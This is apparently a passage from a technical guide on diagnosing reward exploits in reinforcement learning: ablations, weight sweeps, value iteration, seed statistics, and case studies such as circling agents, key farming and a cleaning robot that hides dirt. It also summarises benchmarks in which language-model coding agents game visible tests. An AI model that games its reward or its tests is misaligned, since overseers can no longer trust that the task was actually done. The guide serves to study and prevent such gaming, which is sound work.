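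In the walking robot, the penalty for falling interferes with learning. The reward function rewards moving forward and penalizes falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress, so it may learn to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the agent expected almost no progress. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robots made significantly more progress early in training. The agent eventually learned to walk with the original weights too, so standing still was a learning failure.

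MacGlashan and colleagues also followed the influences through a single run. The reward for progress dominated except at two moments. When the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, the penalty for falling dominated until the robot steadied itself. The penalty dominated again when an obstacle blocked the robot, which shows that it preferred to stand still when it couldn't advance. They suggest that more exploration may be needed if the robot could get past the obstacle. A log with one total per episode would have combined both moments with the rest of the run.

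#### The cost and the limits

Learning a separate value estimate for each reward term is harder than learning one for the total reward. MacGlashan and colleagues compared soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with versions that split its Q-function by reward term, on eight simulated control tasks. The simplest split version performed significantly worse than the original. After they changed how the network combines the errors from the different terms and how it guards against overestimating returns, the split version did slightly better overall than the original. Splitting therefore need not hurt performance, but an engineer who adds it carelessly may create a learning failure while looking for a reward fault.

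The agent's estimates can also be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the estimated total for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty's true total cannot. Errors are most likely for actions the agent seldom takes, and an exploiting agent seldom takes the intended ones. If the circling agent has hardly ever entered the goal, its estimate for entering may be far from 1.02, so the engineer should check the estimates against returns from runs in which the agent did enter.

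The method needs a reward that is a weighted sum, and it works best with algorithms that learn a Q-function. It is less suited to algorithms that improve the policy directly from observed returns, such as PPO, which Wang and colleagues used for their MiniGrid agents. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the estimates describe only the current policy, so, like rescored runs, they can't be used to predict what an agent would do after training with new weights.

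## What does removing or reweighting a reward term prove?

To find out what an agent would do under a different reward, the engineer has to change the reward and train again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates two kinds of experiment. An ablation removes one component and holds the rest fixed, and a sensitivity analysis changes a parameter, such as the weight of a reward term. For tracing an exploit, this gives three designs:

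- Removing one term at a time from the full reward shows whether the exploit depends on that term when all the others are present.
- Adding one term at a time to the base reward shows whether that term can produce the exploit by itself.
- Sweeping one term's weight shows where the agent's behaviour changes.

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies, removing or reweighting reward terms. In one task, a simulated arm with 26 muscles has to press whichever of four coloured buttons matches a display. The reward has a bonus for pressing the right button and a penalty for the distance between the finger and that button. With only the distance penalty, the arm moved to the right button but touched it from the side without pressing it properly. With only the bonus, it learned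 to press the green button and little else. Both versions succeeded less than 25 percent of the time, while an arm trained on both terms succeeded almost every time. So removing the distance penalty would stop the side-touching, but the arm would hardly learn the task.

Selder and colleagues then swept the weight of the bonus. At 0.25 the arm still approached buttons without pressing them, and at 0.5 it succeeded every time with all but one version of an added effort penalty. They didn't compare returns, so the sweep doesn't show whether hovering near the button had a higher return than pressing it at 0.25 or was just easier to learn.

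Testing several weights can also correct a hasty conclusion from an ablation. Wang and colleagues gave agents a bonus for seeing unfamiliar states. On a small version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded almost every time without the bonus, 15 percent of the time with a bonus weight of 0.1, and every time with a weight of 0.01. Someone who compared only the first two settings would wrongly conclude that the bonus ruins learning.

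### Terms that act together

The designs can give opposite answers about the same reward. Suppose the designer of the grid task adds two forward bonuses of 0.006 each, perhaps one for moving and one for facing open floor while moving, and every forward step earns both. At a discount of 0.99, circling earns a higher return than finishing once the total bonus exceeds about 0.0101 per step.

| Forward bonuses in the reward | Total per step | Return for finishing | Return for circling |
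|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Either one | 0.006 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.012 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The circling depends on the sum of the two bonuses, so neither is the sole cause. Removing either bonus stops it, and cutting each to 0.005 would work as well. Adding just one of them to the base reward does not produce it. An engineer who only removes terms will therefore conclude that both bonuses are causes, while one who only adds terms will conclude that neither is, even though both experiments are correct.

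If the two bonuses were 0.02 each, the results would swap, because either bonus alone would make circling the better choice. Removing just one would leave the exploit in place, so neither would seem to cause it. Adding them one at a time would show that each is enough to cause the exploit.

Training on every combination of shaping terms avoids these mistakes, but the number of combinations doubles with each term. Six terms give 64 combinations, compared with 14 if you train only on the full reward, the base reward, six single-term removals and six single-term additions. Rescoring saved runs under all 64 combinations takes much less compute, and you then need to train on only the few combinations on either side of the point where the ranking changes.

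A sweep has the same weakness, because the weight at which the behaviour flips depends on the other terms. With one bonus fixed at 0.006, the ranking flips when the other reaches about 0.004. If an engineer then removes the fixed bonus, that threshold may no longer hold.

### Why an exploit can vanish for the wrong reason

Retraining changes more than the ranking of policies. The new agent also explores different places, receives rewards of a different size and learns at a different speed, and any of these differences may make the exploit disappear.

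Removing a shaping term can also end an exploit by reducing exploration, which is the easiest explanation to overlook. In the faulty goal sensor example, the agent can trip the sensor five steps from the start. Suppose a forward bonus of 0.005 keeps the agent moving, so it trips the sensor. A new agent trained without the bonus mostly turns on the spot and never reaches the sensor. The exploit is gone, but the flaw in the base reward remains, because tripping the sensor still has the higher base return. The problem shows up in the task metric, since the new agent doesn't reach the goal either. An ablation should count as a cure only if the exploit disappears and the task metric improves.

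The engineer can also remove the term and continue training the agent that already exploits the reward. If the agent stops using the exploit, the reason can't be that it failed to find it. If it continues, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may only be repeating behavior it learned with the term in place.

#### The size of the rewards

Removing a term also changes the scale of the agent's reward. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with unusually many training runs, 20 for most settings, each with a different random seed. The task is again the one with the key and the locked door. The shaping reward gives the agent three "needs", for new views, for picking something up and for opening a door. The needs grow over time, and the agent earns reward by relieving them.

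Some agents exploited this reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. At one growth rate, 9 of 20 agents did so, but none of 20 did when Metoyer switched off a common setting called advantage normalisation. The learning algorithm, PPO, estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and normalisation rescales those estimates to a standard size in every batch of experience. A likely explanation is that before an agent has ever reached the goal, normalisation magnifies whatever small bonuses it has been getting. If so, deleting one reward term from a normalised agent also magnifies the remaining terms, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the deleted term.

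Metoyer's sweep of the growth rate shows that changing the reward can make an exploit more common without making it the better strategy. When the needs grew by 1/160 per step, none of 20 agents farmed the key. The number rose to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Because the reward is the drop in the agent's needs, an agent that doesn't solve the task can't earn more than 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a route on every one that solved the task and earned more than this, at every growth rate in the experiments. By the definitions used here, the farming is therefore a learning failure, even though changing the reward makes it come and go. The check is limited because it assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7×7 area.

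Another of Metoyer's experiments looks even more like a clean diagnosis. The agent gets an extra action that resets its needs to zero, which earns the whole satisfaction reward at once. With this action available, 1 of 20 agents solved the task. Charging for each press gave these results:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
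| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer calculated the optimal policy on a smaller grid and found that it stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. This seems consistent with the sweep, in which the trained agents' behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. But below 0.0114, the optimal policy presses once or twice and then solves the task, while the trained agents kept pressing, never learned the task, and chose actions almost at random. The penalty therefore fixed a training failure, since the reward already ranked a policy that solves the task highest.

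Removing the satisfaction reward raised the number of successful agents from 1 to 11 out of 20. With normalisation off, no agent solved the task with or without the reward.

#### The length of the episodes

A circling agent in the grid task uses 640 steps per episode and a finishing agent uses 20, so after 3,000 episodes the circling agent has 1.92 million steps of experience and the finishing agent has 60,000. Because agents trained for the same number of episodes can have such different amounts of experience, it is safer to compare rewards after the same number of steps.

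Changing a reward term can also change episode length, which affects any measurement taken per episode. In Metoyer's experiment with press penalties, a typical episode late in training lasted 635 steps with no penalty and 22 with a penalty of 1 per press. Presses per episode would have fallen even if the agents had pressed at the same rate per step, so Metoyer also reported presses per step.

#### Changing one property instead of deleting the term

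Many of these problems shrink if the engineer changes only the suspected property. If the agent may be able to collect the forward bonus forever, the engineer can give it only for the first 20 forward steps. With a bonus of 0.02, finishing still returns 1.19, but circling returns 0.36 instead of 2.00. The agent has the same encouragement to move at the start of the episode. If circling stops, that is much stronger evidence against the unlimited bonus than if it had stopped after the bonus was deleted. Metoyer used a control of this kind, which rewarded each event once per episode, and its agents solved the task. For language models, *What Broke & Why* similarly distinguishes between changing the form of a reward and removing one signal.

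Changing a reward term's form can also make it work when changing its weight does not. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot learns to hook an object while a penalty discourages jerky control. With the plain penalty, the robot succeeded only at a weight of 0.02, and its training became unstable. With a threshold in the penalty, it succeeded at all three weights tested, up to 2.0.

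### Exploits that only a stronger agent finds

Removing a reward term can weaken an agent, and a weaker agent may be unable to carry out the exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies with networks of different sizes, the largest up to ten thousand times the size of the smallest in some environments. For five of the nine rewards, performance on the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

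In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten the average journey, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to slow down but the stopped car never reached its destination. Testing the reward only with a small network would have missed this exploit.

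Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised it and then lowered it, and in the traffic task, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered it. Four of the faulty rewards did no harm in the comparison of network sizes. In the same traffic simulator, one reward gave too little weight to acceleration and another gave too little to lane changes, but only the second caused trouble, so a wrong weight is not enough to predict an exploit.

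Later results on language models are mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents see one set of tests and hid another that combined the same features. Almost every model passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, but the gap between visible and hidden results never closed completely, and it was wider for larger programs. Some of the gap in weaker models may come from being unable to make the features work together rather than from gaming the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports less hacking in more capable models from one developer, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports higher exploit rates in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning than in models aligned for production use.

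These studies don't contradict the earlier result, because they compare finished models, whereas Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on the same faulty reward. Greater ability seems to make hacking more likely in some ways and less likely in others. An agent has to discover an exploit before it can use it, and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) language models often needed several games to find a hidden solution. But a more able agent can also earn the reward by doing the task as intended. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), an easier set of tasks was enough to keep one small model from hacking, while another that solved fewer of them went back to it.

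Removing a helpful shaping term can increase or decrease exploits. The agent may become too weak to find the exploit, or too weak to do the task as intended, which leaves the exploit as its best source of reward. If the exploit disappears, repeating the ablation with a larger network or a longer run helps to tell whether it will return.

### Results that depend on the learner

Agents of similar ability can respond differently to the same reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the details behind Knox's remarks on Hungry-Thirsty, a task in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each reward function was a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose the numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded functions that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196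 reward functions.

They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how much time the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed the discount or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked the functions again. They also compared four algorithms, using 107 reward functions that people had written in a user study. The table gives Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between rankings on which the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based.

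| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Other pairs of PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked it as an extreme case, so they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

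The low correlations call for some caution because ten noisy training runs per reward function will blur any ranking, and the score covers all of training, so it depends partly on learning speed. Changing the discount also changes which behaviour a reward favours, as it does in the grid task, so some of the disagreement may be correct. Changing the learning rate doesn't have that effect, though, and the rankings disagreed just as much there. The experiments also cover only one small task.

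An ablation compares two reward functions, and Booth and colleagues found that such comparisons often change with the learner. If an engineer removes a term and the exploit disappears under PPO, that shows only that the term was at fault for PPO with those settings. Metoyer's results also vary with the task. In KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door, no agents farmed the key at the end of training, at growth rates where many did in the original task.

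Booth and colleagues also warn that if designers tuned the reward with a component of the learning algorithm in place, removing that component may lower performance only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. The same applies to reward terms, since designers usually tune the other weights with the suspect term in place. Engineers can guard against this by repeating the main comparison with another learner, or at least another learning rate. They can also compare returns, which involves no learner.

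### How many runs to compare, and what to count

Training results vary by chance, so one run of each version proves little. Suppose three agents train with the forward bonus and all of them circle, and three train without it and none does. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split this extreme would be if the bonus made no difference. In that case, the three circling agents would be equally likely to be any three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three agents from six, and in two of them the circling agents all come from the same group, so the probability is 2/20, or 0.10. With five agents in each group and the same perfect split, there are 252 ways, and the probability is 2/252, or 0.008.

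| Runs of each version | Circling with the bonus | Circling without it | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.023 |

Three seeds can't reach the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 even with a perfect result, and five reach it only if the result is nearly perfect. Testing several terms makes the threshold harder to reach, because each p-value should be multiplied by the number of terms tested. With six terms, 0.008 becomes 0.048.

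A few seeds are also weak evidence that an exploit is gone. If none of three new agents exploits the reward, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true exploit rate still extends to 71 percent. The upper limit is 52 percent if none of five does, and 17 percent if none of 20 does.

It is better to count the seeds that show the exploit than to average returns across seeds. Removing or reweighting a term changes the reward, so returns from the different versions are not on the same scale. If three agents finish the grid task and two circle when the bonus is 0.02, the average undiscounted return is about 6. Without the bonus, all five finish and the average falls to 1, although the agents have improved. The study of the flying robot avoided this problem by reporting only the task-related part of the reward. The average of 6 is also far from any agent's return, since each agent trained with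 the bonus scored either 1.4 or 12.8.

Counting the agents that exploit a reward requires a definition of the exploit, and a careless one will include agents that have merely failed to learn. Metoyer first labelled an agent as looping if it pressed the reset action more than five times per episode. An agent choosing actions at random would press it about 91 times in a full-length episode, so every agent that never learned the task got the label. Testing the definition on a random policy beforehand would expose the problem. The count should also be reported with a task metric, and sometimes with several. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), for example, removing one term from a language model's reward lowered its score on one benchmark and raised it on another.

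Writing down the expected result before training also helps, because any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. Metoyer did this, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One was a formula for how often agents would farm the key. It predicted that at most two in ten would do so after the discount was lowered to 0.95, but seven did, the same number as before.

These tests take a long time when training is slow. Each of Selder and colleagues' agents took 12 to 72 hours to train. Removing three terms in turn, with five seeds for each version and five for the full reward, takes 20 runs, or 10 to 60 days on one machine. Selder and colleagues saved time by running fewer repeats, mainly for the settings that performed badly. That is sensible when the aim is to find a reward that works, but an engineer looking for the cause of an exploit needs the repeats for those settings.

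## Would the exploit remain under the sparse task reward alone?

An ablation usually removes one shaping term and keeps the others. An engineer can also remove all of them and find the optimal behavior under the base reward alone. If the task is small enough to solve exactly, this doesn't require training an agent.

### Solving the task under each reward

The standard way to solve a small task is value iteration. The computer keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state and repeatedly updates it:

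V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)].

maxₐ is the largest value over the possible actions, and E is the average over what may happen next. Once the estimates stop changing, the optimal policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The engineer solves the task once with the base reward and once with the full reward, runs both policies, and compares them on the task metric. If only the base reward's policy completes the task, the exploit is a shaping artifact. If the base reward's policy also exploits, the exploit is a base flaw. If both policies complete the task but the trained agent does not, training has failed.

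Booth and colleagues ran this test on reward functions that 30 practitioners wrote for Hungry-Thirsty, a task in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. The sparse reward gives 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. This is also the task metric, so the sparse reward itself has no flaw. They solved the task with the sparse reward at a discount of 0.99, and again with each practitioner's reward and chosen discount. They ran each pair of policies for 100 episodes with the same random seed, and called a reward valid if its policy spent as much time not hungry as the sparse reward's policy.

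Food and water are each in a corner of the grid, and some layouts are harder than others. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 percent) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47 percent) were valid when they were in opposite corners. Every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward, so shaping wasn't necessary, yet 97 percent of the participants shaped their rewards.

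One of the invalid rewards was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the practitioner's ranking of the four conditions from worst to best looks sensible.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. Suppose that the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that the study used. Each step brings a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Even if the agent is lucky and arrives without getting thirsty, its trip goes like this:

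- walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- eating lasts ten steps on average, with thirst setting in on the last, and earns 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65
- walking back, hungry and thirsty, earns 9 × (−1.0) = −9

The trip earns a total of 2.35 over 28 steps, or 0.08 per step, so the agent does better by never leaving the water. Under the sparse reward, the same trip earns 10 and staying in the water earns nothing.

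Another practitioner's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid in the adjacent layout but not in the opposite one. By the same arithmetic, staying at the water earns 0.5 per step, while a lucky trip earns 0.68 per step when the food is three steps away but 0.48 when it is nine. The practitioner told the researchers that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would rather stay at the water and collect it than search for food.

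This result also shows a risk of testing a reward on a smaller copy of a task, as an engineer might do when the full version cannot be solved. The distances in the smaller copy may be short enough to hide the exploit.

Most participants (83 percent) described comparing how good the immediate states were, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Value iteration reveals the mistake because it adds up the rewards over time.

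The test has limits. The practitioners chose their own discounts, so a reward could fail because of its discount rather than its four numbers. An engineer can separate the two causes by solving the base reward at both discounts. Value iteration also needs a model of how the environment responds to every action and must visit every state. The smaller Hungry-Thirsty grid has 64 states (16 squares times four conditions), but a simulated robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many.

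### Why training from scratch is a poor substitute

In a larger task, the obvious alternative is to remove the shaping term and train a new agent on the task reward alone. If the exploit comes back, the task reward probably has a flaw. If it doesn't, the new agent may just have learned nothing.

That is the likely result whenever the designer had a good reason to add shaping. In the MiniGrid study by Wang and colleagues, for instance, agents without shaping solved the key-and-door task 99.8 percent of the time on a 5×5 grid and 2.3 percent on an 8×8 grid. If an agent almost never reaches the goal, we can't learn from it whether the goal earns more reward than some exploit, and the agent would probably miss any exploit that was just as hard to find.

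*Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) describes a similar failure with simulated walking robots. The robots earned reward only within 50 centimetres of a target. Trained on this reward alone, none of them had solved the task after 20,000 episodes. When they also learned basic movement skills, with the target reward unchanged, the four-legged and six-legged robots solved it in roughly 800 episodes and the two-legged ones in roughly 2,000.

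Training from scratch under the sparse reward alone can be a fair test when the agent still learns the task, because the engineer can then see whether it also exploits that reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Training was slower with a simple reward of −1 per step and +100 for success than with a reward for each useful turn, but over five runs the agents eventually performed equally well.

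An unshaped agent that does learn something can also mislead, because the strategy it learns may not be optimal under the task reward. The developers of one agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, reported that without shaping, self-play training settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Their shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9 percent of games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play from a later agent trained on wins and losses alone. The win/loss reward therefore didn't make the aggressive strategy optimal, and the earlier result looks like a learning failure.

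The newer project also compared shaped and unshaped training, with four runs of each. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, or about 63 percent, and the best unshaped agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones. Comparing the agents only after 24 hours would have overstated how much the final behaviour depended on shaping.

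### Training from two starting points

In a better test, the engineer continues training a copy of the exploiting policy and a copy of the reference policy on the base reward alone. Neither has to discover its behaviour from scratch, and the experiment shows whether this training moves each one away from its starting behaviour.

| Agent that starts with the exploit | Agent that starts with the intended behaviour | What it suggests |
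|---|---|---|
| Changes to the intended behaviour | Keeps it | The base reward prefers the intended behaviour |
| Keeps the exploit | Changes to the exploit | Base flaw |
| Keeps the exploit | Keeps the intended behaviour | Undecided, because neither agent found the other's behaviour |
| Changes to something else | Changes to something else | Another exploit, or unstable training |

If the exploiting agent switches to the intended behaviour under the sparse task reward, the cause may be the extra training rather than the removal of shaping. To check this, the engineer needs a control, a second copy of the exploiting agent trained for the same number of steps on the full reward. If the control keeps exploiting while the agent on the sparse task reward stops, the shaping was sustaining the exploit. If both stop, the original problem was a learning failure.

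When the reference agent starts using the exploit, the engineer should check whether its return under the task reward rose. A rise means training found behavior that earns more of that reward, while a fall means the agent has lost its skill.

#### When an agent stays put

An agent that keeps exploiting after the shaping term is removed may do so only because it gets no reward signal. In the grid task with the forward bonus, circling has a base return of 0, so once the engineer removes the bonus, every episode earns 0 and the data favour no action over another. The agent may go on circling for thousands of episodes, even though reaching the goal has a base return of 0.83. It would be a mistake to blame the base reward, which is sound in this example.

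The log shows whether the exploiting agent collected any base reward during retraining. If it collected none, its behaviour is not evidence of which strategy the base reward favours. The agent that trips the faulty goal sensor earns a base return of 0.96 in every episode. If it keeps using the exploit, a lack of reward signal is not the reason, and the engineer can compare its return with the 0.83 for an honest run.

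The same problem arises when a distance reward leads an agent into a trap, as with the agent pressed against a wall in the earlier example. Removing the distance reward would leave the agent with no reward at all, so it might well stay there. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) instead describes adding a reward for avoiding such a trap. The agent then quickly learned to reach the goal, so the trap had been a learning failure.

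A circling agent may also stop circling without learning the task. Many algorithms include a small bonus for acting unpredictably, to encourage exploration. When every other reward is zero, the agent can only increase this bonus, so it drifts towards random movement. The circling disappears but the task metric stays at zero, so the agent hasn't switched to the intended behaviour.

#### When a good policy gets worse

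The reference agent can lose its skill even though the base reward favors what it was doing. This can happen because many agents estimate the return from each state, and training with shaping makes those estimates include the shaping reward. In the grid task, the agent that reaches the goal expects a return of 1.19 at the start but gets only 0.83 without the bonus, so its actions look worse than expected even when they are the best available. The engineer can avoid this by first holding the policy fixed and retraining only the estimates until they match the base reward.

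Long tasks add another difficulty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, study robots that must complete several subtasks in order. If a robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, the whole episode earns no reward for overall success. The learning algorithm then rates the earlier actions lower too, although they were correct. Zhang and colleagues call this credit contamination and say that it gets worse as tasks get longer. It will affect a reference agent that usually succeeds less than one that often fails, so the engineer should start with the most reliable reference available.

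*Rank the Episodes* (2021) shows that good behaviour may also depend on help other than the reward. The agents learned partly by imitating their own best past episodes, and the researchers gradually withdrew this imitation. Withdrawing it helped in one MiniGrid task, but in another, with a long chain of rooms, performance dropped sharply near the end of training, as the imitation approached zero. The researchers suggest that the agents still needed to explore, because every episode had a new layout. Someone who withdrew shaping at the same moment would naturally have attributed the drop to the loss of shaping.

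### Helping the agent without changing the reward

If retraining fails for lack of signal, the engineer needs to help the agent find the base reward without adding anything to it.

The simplest way to help an agent find a sparse reward is to begin some episodes close to the goal. In the grid task, an agent that starts three squares from the goal will soon reach it by accident, and the engineer can then move the starting square back a little at a time. In principle this doesn't bias the result, because the update rule for value iteration doesn't depend on where episodes begin, so the best action in a state is the same whether the agent walked there or started there. But the final comparison must still use the original starting squares. If the task has a time limit, the agent should also start with the amount of time it would normally have left.

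**Demonstrations.** Recorded examples of the task can teach an agent the skill it needs to reach the reward. Zhang and colleagues began with robot policies trained by imitation, one of which already succeeded in 89 percent of attempts on a set of long tasks in simulation. Such an agent receives a success reward in most episodes from the start. But demonstrations show only one way of behaving, so an agent that learns from examples of the intended behavior may never find an exploit that scores higher under the base reward. For a fair test, the engineer should also include recordings of the exploit, or use the two starting points described above.

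A curriculum starts with easy versions of the task and makes them harder as the agent improves. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared shaping the environment with shaping the reward, in tasks where the agent received a reward of 100 for each success and the environment never reset. Shaping the environment helped agents learn more consistently than a distance reward or one-time bonuses did. In Hungry-Thirsty, however, a layout with short distances can have a different optimal policy from one with long distances, so the agent needs a last stage of training on the original task.

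These aids also have to last long enough. Osei gave the cleaning robot examples of honest cleaning when training it on the repaired reward. In an earlier version, the robot's own experience gradually overwrote the examples in its memory, and its performance fell back towards the level of the robot that covered the dirt. Keeping the examples in a separate store fixed this.

### What happened when researchers switched shaping off

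Several studies have removed shaping partway through training, but none started with an agent already known to exploit its reward. Their results show what this design can reveal and how it can mislead.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The sparse reward was +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. Agents that don't know how to stand will hardly ever win, so the researchers added rewards for basic skills like staying upright and moving towards the ball. They faded these out over roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training, using

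reward = α × (skill rewards) + (1 − α) × (result of the game),

where α falls from 1 to 0. They also trained agents that received both kinds of reward throughout.

The agents that kept the skill rewards learned to collect them. In sumo they stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. In the penalty game the defender stayed on its feet without defending, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. In series of 800 games, the agents that had finished their training on the sparse reward beat those that had kept the skill rewards by a clear margin.

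The size of the rewards makes a shaping fault plausible. In sumo, the human-shaped agents earned 5 for every step they stayed upright, and the discount factor was 0.995. Standing indefinitely is worth 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as winning immediately. But an agent that wins also collects the standing reward until the match ends, so the comparison depends on how long matches last and what the other terms add. Bansal and colleagues did not compare returns. The kicker and the defender may have missed a better policy under the full reward, especially as the agents that kept the skill rewards also learned more slowly.

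Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, got a very different result with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. They used potential-based shaping and switched it off after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training.

| Training reward | Robot arm | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping throughout | 64.23 | 139.68 |
| Shaping, then sparse after 1/12 of training | 0.00 | 140.75 |
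| Shaping, then sparse after 2/12 of training | 0.00 | 130.63 |
| Shaping, then sparse after 3/12 of training | 0.00 | 142.37 |
| Sparse throughout | 0.00 | 142.50 |

The figures are average performance scores from at least six runs. On the robot arm, the agents scored zero after losing the shaping, the same as if they had never had it. They probably could not yet reach the target reliably when the shaping stopped, and the sparse reward then gave them nothing to learn from. The zero score doesn't mean that they had been exploiting the shaping, because it was potential-based, so reaching the target should have been the best policy before and after the switch. In Lunar Lander, where agents could learn from the sparse reward alone, switching off the shaping made no real difference.

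Both of these studies removed the shaping on a fixed schedule. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) rewarded a four-legged robot for moving towards its target and removed this bonus once the task reward reached half of its maximum. Tying the removal to performance is better for diagnosis than a fixed schedule because it ensures that the agent is already earning task reward when the shaping ends.

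### Exploits that survive without shaping

Rudin and colleagues' robots also show that a sparse reward can have exploits of its own. Their task reward depends only on how close the robot is to its target at the end of a six-second episode. When the researchers measured this for too short a time, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulation stopped before the robot could fall over, but a real robot would crash. The bonus for moving towards the target can't be the cause of this exploit, because the leap earns the task reward itself. The researchers fixed the problem by measuring the distance throughout the last second, so that the robot had to stop at the target and stay there.

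The same robots also learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. The reward included penalties for motor effort and abrupt movements, which are larger when the robot walks. With a discount below 1, a penalty counts for less the later it comes. If the trip takes 10 steps with a penalty of 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, the total penalty, discounted to the start of the episode, is 9.6 for leaving at once and 1.3 for leaving 200 steps later. The reward for arriving comes at the end either way, so waiting is better.

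Removing every shaping term would not eliminate this exploit, because wear and energy use matter in the real task and their penalties belong in the base reward. The penalties describe the task correctly, but discounting makes the total penalty for the trip smaller when the robot delays it. Rudin and colleagues say that their learning algorithm needs a discount below 1 for stability, so they added a small penalty for standing still far from the target. An engineer who retrains on the base reward with the same learner should consider whether discounting is causing the exploit before rewriting that reward.

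#### A base flaw built on purpose

The cleaning robot is the clearest case because Osei designed the flaw and knew where it was. The scripted policies show that the exploit remains without shaping, since covering the dirt and delivering it ended with almost the same sensor count.

The near-tie between the scripted policies comes from the way the sensor works. A cell stops looking dirty as soon as the robot picks up the dirt, so the whole reward for honest cleaning arrives at the pickup, and carrying the dirt to the bin earns nothing more. Osei proves an exact relation for this environment:

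gain in sensor count = deliveries + patches covered + dirt still in the robot's hands at the end.

The sensor therefore gives the same credit for all three outcomes, and only deliveries are what the designer wanted.

The tie holds only for the final count. The agent trained with a discount of 0.95, so how soon the count rose also mattered. The robot can cover patches one after another, but it can carry only one load at a time. For example, suppose patches are two steps apart and the bin is three steps from each. Covering takes three steps per patch, including the action itself, so the rewards arrive on steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 and have a discounted total of 2.91. Honest cleaning needs a trip to the bin and back between pickups, so the rewards arrive on steps 3, 11, 19 and 27 and have a discounted total of 2.16. With these numbers, the exploit clearly earns more than honest cleaning under the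 base reward.

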